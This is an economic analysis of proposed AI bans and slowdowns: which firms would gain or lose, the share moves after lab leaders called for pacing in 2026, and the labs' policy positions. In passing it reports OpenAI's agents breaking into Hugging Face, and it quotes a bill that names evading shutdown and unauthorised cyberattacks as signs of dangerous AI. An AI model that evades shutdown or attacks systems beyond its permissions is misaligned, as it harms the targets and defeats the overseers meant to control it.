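Cursor met a similar problem a year later. In May 2026 Ramzanali and Wheeler called it the leading independent AI coding company and noted that SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, was likely to buy it. SpaceX did, and in August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the date. Cursor was in a better position than a company that relied on one supplier, because its users could choose among many models and its new owner made models too.

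A ban would not have prevented either decision. Both companies sell programming help, which could stay legal if a person directs the work, and a lab could still refuse to supply a rival. But a refusal would matter less if several labs sold models at the legal limit, because the application company could switch to another without its customers noticing much difference. Competition might also lower the model's price. If the model in the earlier example cost $20 instead of $60, the company could match the $60 price of the lab's assistant and still keep $40 a month from each customer.

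But labs that could no longer sell general agents might move into application companies' markets. An application company would then pay less for models but face stronger competitors. It would also lose the improvements it now gets whenever a lab releases a better model. If its product is only as good as the underlying model, those improvements may be worth more than the discount.

Application companies would disagree with one another about a ban. A company with loyal customers and its own data, such as records of how a law firm drafts its contracts, could do well with cheap models that improve slowly. A company that adds little to a lab's model might do better without a ban, at least until the lab copies its product. Companies that share an owner with a lab, as Cursor now does, would probably follow that owner's interests.

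Many of them could get most of what they want from a milder law. Ramzanali and Wheeler propose that labs should have to serve all customers on fair terms, as railroads and telephone companies had to. Under their proposal, a lab could not cut off a customer for competing with it, slow down a rival's service, or use customers' data to copy those customers' products. These rules would directly address Windsurf's problem, and Windsurf could still build on better models each year.

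## How the answer changes with what the ban leaves legal

People who disagree about which companies would profit from a ban often have different bans in mind. The labs would keep most of their current income if a ban stopped new training but left ChatGPT and Claude on sale, but would lose most of it if a ban took both products off the market.

A ban could take roughly three forms. A training cap limits the computing power used to train new models and leaves existing ones on sale. An agent ban prohibits general agents, including existing ones, but allows general models that work under supervision. A narrow-only rule permits only AI built for a single field.

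### What the proposals would prohibit

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No product now on sale clearly fits that description. The statement sets no limit on computing power, so a company couldn't use it to work out which of its future models would be illegal. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it, according to the full text in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

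*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more specific. Its draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, is a training cap. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the treaty limits training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Developers could not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further, and any run above 10²² would need approval. A technical body could allow larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine, and companies could keep running existing services such as ChatGPT.

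Aguirre sets a much higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for training, and another of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. Below those caps, he would not prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would need approval before training them, and would be liable for any harm even without proof of fault. He expects most companies not to build them on those terms. His plan would therefore ban agents in practice only if regulators refused approval or the liability deterred companies.

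US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune those systems, or deploy any that had not already been released. The pause would end once a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, and companies would then need its approval. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the bill was still in committee. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a bill with the same aim in the United Kingdom.

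The American bill might also reach products already on sale. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, it would prohibit systems that show early signs of superintelligence, such as evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or improving themselves. If regulators interpret those signs broadly, the bill could in effect ban AI agents.

None of these proposals is a narrow-only rule, but it is useful as the extreme case.

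The table shows how long 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach each training limit at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume in one of their examples.

| Limit | FLOP | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, further training of existing models | 10²³ | 17 minutes |
| Draft treaty, new models | 10²⁴ | 3 hours |
| American bill, temporary pause | 10²⁵ | 28 hours |
| Aguirre, prohibition | 10²⁷ | 4 months |

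Labs publish too little for outsiders to be sure how much computation they used to train their 2026 models. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The current flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly exceed that, so both the treaty and the bill would stop those labs from training replacements on the same scale. No model had reached Aguirre's limit when he proposed it in March 2025. One may have since, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach it in four months and some data centres were already that large in 2025.

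### Gains and losses under each ban

The next table compares each group's earnings with and without a ban, assuming that most countries adopt the same ban and that the training cap uses the draft treaty's limits. The entries are judgements, not profit estimates.

| Group | Training cap | Agent ban | Narrow-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Loss for the leaders. They keep today's products but lose the growth their contracts depend on. | Loss. Customers must supervise work they now hand over. | Heaviest loss. ChatGPT and Claude become illegal in their present form. |
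| Narrow-tool firms | Small gain. Stronger agents don't arrive, but Cowork and Muse stay. | Gain. Fewer products can replace theirs, though supervised AI still reduces seats. | Gain for firms with narrow models of their own, unclear for those that rely on the labs. |
| Application companies | Unclear. The models they use stay available but stop improving. | Unclear. Assistants stay legal, but independent agents don't. | Loss. Most of their products run on general models. |
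| Hyperscalers | Unclear. Growth slows, but so does spending on data centres. | Unclear. Google's search could gain while its cloud business loses. | Loss for Amazon and Microsoft, unclear for Google, whose search no longer competes with chatbots. |
| Chip makers | Loss. Orders fall towards the number needed to replace old chips. | Loss. Agents use far more computing than chatbots. | Loss. Narrow models can need very little computing. |
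| Open-weight developers | Unclear. Released models stay in use, but no larger ones can follow. | Loss. Anyone can turn their models into agents. | Loss. Their general models become illegal. |

### A cap below today's best models

Whether a training cap protects the leading labs depends on its level. Aguirre's cap would let followers catch up with any leader whose models were trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft treaty would bar followers from training any model above 10²⁴ FLOP, while labs that had already trained much larger models could go on selling them. Of all these proposals, the treaty fits the lock-in argument best.

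Better training methods would eventually let smaller models catch up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a newcomer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would need about four years to match a model trained with a hundred times as much. But the treaty would also restrict research into better methods, so the leaders might stay ahead for much longer.

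Their products would age, however, because the treaty would allow too little further training to teach an old model much about new events or new programming languages. Labs could still improve the software around the model, since the treaty doesn't restrict prompting and other methods that leave the model's parameters alone. Cowork and Muse could stay on sale and even improve, so narrow-tool firms would get only limited protection.

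A treaty signed now might be stricter than the 2025 draft. When Scher and colleagues wrote that draft, it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They say that if a model could automate a large part of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Anthropic has since told investors that AI might soon accelerate its own progress dramatically. If Anthropic is right, a training cap would need some of the features of an agent ban, and the labs could lose products that the 2025 draft would have let them keep.

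### What counts as supervision

Under an agent ban, how much business a lab lost would depend heavily on how much supervision the law required. Suppose a programmer can check the finished work of ten agents but can approve the individual steps of only one. If the law requires approval of every step, that programmer's use of the model falls by up to 90%. If checking the finished work is enough, the lab might lose very little of its programming business.

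The definition of autonomy matters just as much. Aguirre treats a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight. His exemption for passive AI covers only systems that remain very limited even after modest modification. Many chatbots might fail that test, because a programmer can make one an agent by connecting it to other software. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can block such connections or require a person's approval, but a developer that has published its model's parameters cannot. An agent ban could therefore cost the labs some sales while removing some of their cheapest competitors.

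### Narrow products built on general models

A rule that allowed only narrow AI seems best for firms that sell narrow tools, though some of them, including Salesforce and ServiceNow, rely partly on general models. Harvey's legal assistant does one kind of work, but it runs on a model that can do many others. Harvey could carry on if regulators looked only at the finished product, but if they looked at the model, it would have to find or train a replacement limited to law.

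Reliable narrow AI could be difficult to build without general training. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre points out that even self-driving cars, whose task is nominally narrow, need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable. He suggests that a developer with a fixed computing budget might spend half on general training and half on one field. A strict rule allowing only narrow AI would prohibit this, so the firms most likely to gain would be those that already have a good narrow model or whose software barely uses AI.

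Chip makers could expect to gain little from a ban that left only specialized AI legal. Training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

### National bans and foreign rivals

American labs would fare much worse under a national ban than an international one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. American labs could then start losing foreign customers to rivals with better products. In November 2026 Amodei rejected a pause or ban for a similar reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

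Aguirre accepts that developers can usually evade a local ban by moving. His plan begins with an American pause on training above his cap, but the pause would also cover foreign companies that do business in the United States or use chips made there. The government could lift the pause if other countries refused to take similar steps, so a lab that disliked it would have some reason to hope negotiations failed.

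The Sanders and Casar bill is national too, although it calls for international agreements. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would prohibit both developing and distributing superintelligence, so foreign labs could not legally sell it to Americans. This would protect American software firms at home but not abroad. Consider a hypothetical firm that earns $30 billion a year at home and $15 billion a year abroad. If superintelligent agents would halve both, an international ban would save the firm $22.5 billion a year, and a national ban would save it $15 billion.

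Chip makers, by contrast, would prefer a purely American ban to the draft treaty. Under an American ban, Nvidia could keep selling to foreign developers wherever export controls allowed, and those developers might buy more chips to overtake the American labs. Under the treaty, governments would normally refuse sales to countries outside it, and could limit the world's production of AI chips to replacements and a modest expansion. MIRI adds that the treaty would restrict research into more efficient chips, which would remove the usual reason to replace a working chip.

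The treaty's rules on data centres would bring hyperscalers some business and some risk. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into one of these large data centres and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. But if inspectors could not verify what a data centre's chips were doing, its owner would have to switch them off.

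### Models that people have already downloaded

No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept this and try only to prevent large modifications. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of those were open-weight. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

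All three are above the treaty's limit for new models and below the American bill's. Under the treaty, nobody could train a successor on the same scale, but the existing models would remain cheap competition for the labs. Under the bill, American developers could keep modifying these models and train new ones with nearly twice the computation of gpt-oss-120B, while the leading labs' larger projects stopped. So the pause would give open-weight developers time to catch up, which would also benefit application companies that build on their models.

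Followers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Aguirre would count the large model's training computation towards the small model's total, which would favour the leaders because followers could not use distillation to avoid his cap.

An agent ban would be hard to enforce against models already in circulation. Even the draft treaty would not monitor clusters of 16 H100s or fewer, so someone could run a downloaded model as an illegal agent on one of these. Banks probably wouldn't take the risk, but a small business might. A firm that sells accounting software to small businesses could therefore gain less from the ban than one that sells to banks.

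### How large the remaining industry would be

In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says that AI tools "would still be an enormous industry". Smaller models would still need huge amounts of specialised hardware, and companies would work on making those models better and more varied. He thinks there would probably be more room for startups, because companies with runaway general AI would "eat all of the startups as a snack". He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation, with further refinement, could power 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth.

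Aguirre gives no revenue figure, but the labs' current sales are a starting point. Anthropic was earning about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, and OpenAI nearly $50 billion. A training cap would leave most of these sales legal, and they could grow a great deal as more businesses adopted existing models.

Anthropic would need that growth to pay its suppliers. It owes them an average of $116 billion a year from late 2027, and its revenue would have to rise by about 70% to cover those payments, not counting salaries and other costs. Ending the SpaceXAI deal could save up to $37 billion a year. At its recent rate of growth, Anthropic could plausibly earn enough from existing models if prices held.

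Competition from cheap models such as GLM-5.2 might push prices down. If Anthropic's prices fell to a sixth of their current level, what now sells for a dollar would bring in about 17 cents, and serving the customer already costs about 15. Anthropic would have almost nothing left for its other expenses unless it also cut the cost of running its models. The industry could be enormous, as Aguirre expects, with most of the benefit going to customers and application companies.

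Even a profitable tool business might not compensate a lab for what it gave up. Aguirre describes the prize in the race as a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output. If a lab thinks it has a 10% chance of capturing 5% of that output, its expected revenue from the race is $500 billion a year, more than seven times what Anthropic earns now. At a 1% chance, its expected revenue is $50 billion a year, and AI tools could plausibly replace that revenue.

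## What share prices showed when lab leaders called for a slowdown

Software shares rose and chip shares fell on Monday, 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and the leaders of rival labs agreed with him. This is roughly what you would expect from the arguments about displaced firms and chip makers. But investors were reacting to a possible slowdown rather than a ban, and the day's many other news stories may also have moved prices.

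### Prices at the close

Shares of chip makers and their suppliers fell the most. The PHLX semiconductor index fell 5.9% and Nvidia fell 3.4%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Corning, Teradyne and Coherent, which supply AI hardware, each fell at least 12%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*.

The IGV fund, which holds shares in many software companies, rose 5%, and ServiceNow rose 7.4%, Asianet Newsable reports. Cybersecurity companies gained even more, led by CrowdStrike, which rose 14%. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each gained 2% or more, although they are among the biggest buyers of AI chips.

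Some press reports give prices from partway through the trading day, which can differ from closing prices. Roytburg's prices from 11:26 that morning show Microsoft up only 1.6%, Meta up about 1.4% and Amazon down about 1.6%. Sector averages can also mislead, because they combine companies whose shares moved differently. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 technology sector fell 1.67%, but that sector includes both Nvidia and ServiceNow, which moved in opposite directions.

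### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The researcher finds the day investors learned the news, estimates how the shares would have moved without it, and subtracts that from the actual move. Researchers used this kind of reasoning to find that tobacco shares rose in response to the cigarette advertising ban.

The change in the whole market is the simplest estimate of how each share would have moved anyway. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% on 14 September, so the calculation adds 0.5 percentage points to each company's move. The table includes Adobe and Broadcom, whose closing figures come from Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Chip-Ausverkauf drückt Wall Street ins Minus*.

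| Shares | Change on 14 September | Change compared with the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | +14% | +14.5% |
| ServiceNow | +7.4% | +7.9% |
| Adobe | +5.3% | +5.8% |
| IGV software fund | +5% | +5.5% |
| Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | +2% or more each | +2.5% or more each |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.9% |
| Broadcom | −4.8% | −4.3% |
| PHLX chip index | −5.9% | −5.4% |

Some shares usually move more than the market, and a more careful study would adjust for this. If chip shares normally fell 2% whenever the S&P 500 fell 1%, they would have lost about 1% anyway, and the news would account for a fall of 4.9% instead of 5.4%.

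The S&P 500 is also an imperfect comparison because the slowdown call affected the index. Choe (2026) points out in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that Nvidia pulled the market down more than any other stock that day. More of the companies in the index rose than fell, and without the call the index might not have fallen at all. But neither correction would change the figures by much more than half a point.

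This was the chip index's worst day since July, but a drop of this size may not have been unusual. The index had fallen at least as far about two months earlier without any such call from the labs.

### From a price change to the effect of a slowdown

A 5% rise doesn't mean investors thought a slowdown would make software companies 5% more valuable. They couldn't be sure that a slowdown would happen, so the price rose by only part of the effect they expected:

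change in price ≈ rise in the probability of a slowdown × effect of a slowdown on the company's value

Suppose a share is worth $100 without a slowdown, and investors thought on Friday that a slowdown was impossible. If the price rose 5% to $105 on Monday, investors could now be giving a slowdown a 10% chance and expecting it to raise the share's value by 50%, to $150. They could also be giving it a 25% chance and expecting a 20% increase, to $120.

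Nobody knows how much investors' estimates of the probability of a slowdown changed on 14 September. If the slowdown call explains the whole 5.4% fall in chip shares, the probability must have risen by at least about 5 percentage points, since a company can't lose more than all its value. Corning's 12% fall would require a rise of at least 12 points, and that minimum assumes a slowdown would make Corning worthless, which is very hard to believe. Some of the fall in these shares therefore probably had another cause.

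Several analysts doubted there would be much of a slowdown. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that the labs were "not actually slowing down" until they announced a halt to training. Bank of America expected the industry to regulate itself without materially reducing investment, and still thought AI capital spending could triple to $3 trillion by 2030. If most investors agreed, the probability of a slowdown rose only a little, so either a slowdown would have a very large effect on share prices or other news moved them.

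We can learn more from the relative sizes of the moves than from the sizes themselves. If investors raised the probability of a slowdown by the same amount for every company, that amount cancels out when we compare two of them. Software's 5.5% gain and the chip index's 5.4% loss would then mean that a slowdown would help software companies about as much as it would hurt chip companies, in percentage terms. This works only if nothing else moved the two groups.

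#### A delay and a permanent ban

A ban could have a much larger effect than a slowdown because it would remove the threat to software firms instead of delaying it. Morningstar's strategist described a slowdown as a "stay of execution" for those firms.

A hypothetical firm earns $10 million a year until general agents destroy its business in five years. Its investors want a 10% annual return, so they value each year's profit at about 9% less than the previous year's.

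| What happens | Value of the firm | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents destroy the business after 5 years | $38 million | |
| A slowdown delays this until year 7 | $49 million | 28% |
| A permanent ban prevents it | $100 million | 164% |

A 5% rise in this firm's shares could mean that investors thought a slowdown was about 18 percentage points more likely, or that a permanent ban was 3 points more likely. They might also have revised both probabilities, perhaps in opposite directions, since David Sacks, for one, presented a slowdown as an alternative to shutting AI down.

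### Other reasons for the moves

President Trump rejected the labs' calls on the same day. By mid-morning he had written of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and in the afternoon he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage, to say that AI would not be taking over. The PHLX chip index was down almost 6% that morning and closed 5.9% lower, even though Trump's opposition should have made a slowdown less likely and helped chip shares. Investors may have expected his response, or thought the labs might slow down without his support.

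Security companies probably rose because investors feared more attacks by AI. Amodei's essay cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Exame, 2026), and customers who worry about such attacks buy more protection. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, argued that frontier labs would keep advancing even if one company showed restraint. Investors who agreed with him would have bought CrowdStrike because they expected no real slowdown. CrowdStrike's 14% rise is therefore poor evidence that security companies would profit from a slowdown, and even weaker evidence that they would profit from a ban that took the most dangerous agents off the market.

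Fear of attacks is less likely to explain why Intuit, Adobe and Salesforce rose between 4.7% and 5.5%, since they mainly sell products other than protection against them. But some of that rise may have been a recovery. Software shares had fallen the week before, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500 falls as AI worries hit software makers* (2026).

Chip shares, by contrast, had been rising for a long time, and even after the fall the PHLX index was up 57% since the start of the year. Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth said that some chip shares had tripled and that the weekend's news gave their owners a good reason to sell some. A fund that had bought chip shares and bet against software shares would have had to sell chip shares and buy software shares to close both positions. If enough funds did this, they could have produced much of the day's pattern, whatever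 effect they expected a slowdown to have on the companies' value.

Interest rates were moving too. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5%, and traders saw about a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that week. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay for profits many years away. They could explain part of the fall in chip shares, but they should have hurt ServiceNow's shares as well.

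Some companies also had news of their own. Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure* reports that Microsoft published a draft policy that day committing it to keep its AI under human control. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo, but Sam Altman had just said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until the following year. That would delay SoftBank's chance to cash in on its stake whether or not AI development slowed.

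### The rebound a week later

Chip shares recovered quickly. On Monday, 21 September, Arm rose 17%, and Intel and AMD each rose more than 9%. The PHLX index gained at least 6% over that day and the next, according to The Business Times, and the Nasdaq 100 reached its first record high since early June. By the end of the week, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were worth $3 trillion more than at their low on 15 September.

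Most reports gave the popularity of Meta's assistant Muse as the reason. Meta's shares rose 11% on the Monday. An agent that millions of people use needs a lot of computing power, so its success is good for companies that sell chips but bad for companies whose customers might delegate tasks to an agent. Shares in the broker Charles Schwab fell 6.1% on the Tuesday (The Standard, *Nasdaq reaches record high close, AI stocks rally*). Shares in the travel companies Expedia and Airbnb each fell more than 7% on the Wednesday (The Standard, *Wall Street ends down as oil prices, Treasury yields rise*).

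When the shares rebounded, investors had either stopped expecting much of a slowdown or found something they thought mattered more. They may still have been right on 14 September, because a slowdown could be bad for Nvidia even if Muse was good for it. Rhys Williams of Wayve Capital Management said the moves in both directions were hard to explain from a fundamental point of view.

The rebound also supports the first result. Chip makers fell and firms that agents might displace rose when investors expected slower progress, and both moves reversed when investors saw an agent succeed, although many of the firms at risk were different ones. Software shares followed the same pattern, falling after Astra's release and rising on the call for a slowdown. Together, these events are better evidence than any one of them, because the oil price or a bond sale is less likely to explain them all.

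### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so investors could react directly when it announced its own delay. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as people intend). The shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some accounts give a rise of about 7%, which Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, says was the morning's gain.

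If the delay caused the $14.57 rise in Anthropic's share price, investors would seem to think a lab is worth more when it slows down. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth more than $1.4 trillion, so the rise added roughly $250 billion. That is over three years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, more than a six-week delay could plausibly be worth.

Index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares that day, whatever their managers thought of the delay. These funds hold every company in an index, and the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Wang's (2026) *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* cites an estimate that funds tracking the various indexes could buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month. Another estimate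 put their purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the offering. MSCI had announced the addition well in advance, so some traders probably bought early to sell to the funds.

The shares were also already recovering. They had fallen below $83 the week before, then gained about 11% on Friday, 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). More than a third of the rise over the two trading days therefore came before Amodei's announcement. Shares in other AI companies also rose on the Monday, although those companies had not announced any delay. CoreWeave gained nearly 9%, according to UA.News' *Alphabet shares lead Wall Street gains*, and Alphabet gained 7.35% after a broker praised its newest model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

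The delay was also not entirely new. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus.

When Amodei again called for the whole industry to slow down, the rest of the market behaved differently than it had in September, and the PHLX index rose 2.7%. Some software shares fell, including Autodesk by 4.2% and Box by 5.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St. These were among the day's biggest losers, so they are weak evidence about software as a whole. If investors had taken the second call as seriously as the first, chip shares should have done worse.

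### What an actual ban might change

The September result is most likely to hold under a ban for chip makers. Their shares fell when investors thought customers might order fewer chips for a while, and a ban would probably cut orders for much longer. The success of Muse helped chip makers by adding to demand, and an agent ban would remove some of that demand.

Narrow-tool firms would probably gain from a ban too, possibly by more than the September price moves suggest, since a ban could remove the threat that a slowdown only postpones. But the September prices probably didn't reflect the extra competition these firms might face from labs that could no longer build general agents.

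Hyperscalers' gains are the least likely to carry over to a ban. Microsoft and Alphabet probably rose because investors thought they might spend less on data centres, but a ban could also reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic pay them. A ban could protect Alphabet's search business, and its shares fell 3.8% on 23 September, when investors were worried about what Muse might replace. But the whole market fell that day, and US bond yields reached their highest level since 2007.

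Share prices are least informative about the labs. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed on the stock market. SpaceX's shares fell 2%, but AI is only part of its business. Shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, rose, probably for reasons that had little to do with DeepMind.

The closest example of a day when investors feared legal limits on a listed lab is 20 November, when Anthropic fell 8.5% and the PHLX index 10.7%. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* cites election victories by candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction as one cause, but also mentions fears that AI shares were overpriced and a scandal at Nvidia. The falls are only weak evidence that labs would lose from restrictions.

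A surprise vote in Congress on the Sanders and Casar bill would be a much better test, now that Anthropic's shares trade every day. If a betting market also showed how much the vote changed the odds of a ban, a researcher could divide the change in the share price by the change in probability to roughly estimate what investors thought the ban would cost.

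## What the companies have said and done, and what it reveals

The labs' policy papers, delayed models and lobbying are better evidence of what they want than share prices are, because the labs' executives decide on all three. No frontier lab appears to have backed a lasting ban on general AI. The labs have asked for licensing, testing and a slower pace, and they usually want their rivals to accept the same limits.

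| Date | Company | What it asked for | Type of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Licences for the most capable future systems, and perhaps a cap on yearly progress | Licensing, possible slowdown |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Compulsory tests and a government power to block models | Testing |
| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI | Compulsory national tests, outside assessments and incident reports | Testing |
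| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic, supported by the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind | Slower progress, coordinated between labs and governments | Slowdown |
| October 2026 (leaked) | Anthropic | A law on outside evaluation, with a court's power to halt a model | Testing |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | A law with tests and a waiting period before new models help build their successors | Testing and slowdown |
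| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | Shared limits on capability that rise as safety improves | Conditional slowdown |

### From licences to a slower pace

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to take the licences away. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and restrict projects above a high threshold of capability. It also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI improved each year, an early version of pacing. But OpenAI thought the systems then on sale were about as risky as other internet technologies, and it wanted no licences or audits below the threshold, so its proposal would have restricted only products that did not yet exist.

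In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to hold back dangerous models until it had suitable safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without first defining the next, stricter safety level in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did set thresholds for that level. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

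Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and such a promise hurts a lab most when its rivals keep going. The change fits the race example, in which a lab benefits from slowing down only if the other lab does too.

Anthropic then asked the government to set limits for everyone. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could act. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs. Ojha points out in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that governments make companies test those products but do not ban them.

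OpenAI made a similar request on 9 September. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the company wanted Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. It also backed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse, and said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) adds that the duties would fall on a small group of frontier labs and spare startups. OpenAI also said that nobody should pursue AI that develops its own successors without human help until this could be done safely, which would amount to a temporary ban on one kind of research.

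Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for a slowdown. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each lab, labs in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability. He also said that a coordinated plan would let developers do this work without sacrificing commercial advantage, so by his account a lab would give up little by agreeing to it.

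Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier, and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied that "Dario is right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, the labs could keep building stronger agents while delaying their release to customers.

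In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He founded xAI the same year. Amodei now writes that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

### The two essays of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals within hours of each other on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and a slower pace at the frontier overall. Public agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models and could block their training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible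 and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The speed limit would require a lab that has trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety work. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes the difference as a sign of investor pressure on the labs.

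Suppose a lab finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, each model can help with research for 106 days before its successor is ready. With a 90-day wait, it can help for only 30 days. The lab could still use its previous model during the wait, so Anthropic's voluntary rule probably slows its research only a little, but the proposed law could still slow it a lot.

A waiting period might hold back the leading labs more than their followers. Anthropic applies its own rule only to new models that advance the frontier. If the law did the same, a developer six months behind could use each new model immediately and would catch up faster. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic only wants to preserve its lead, at least for this part of the proposal.

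According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, shared the smaller developers' fear of being shut out. He also complained that Amodei had explained how to keep AI under control but not how to control the officials who could switch it off.

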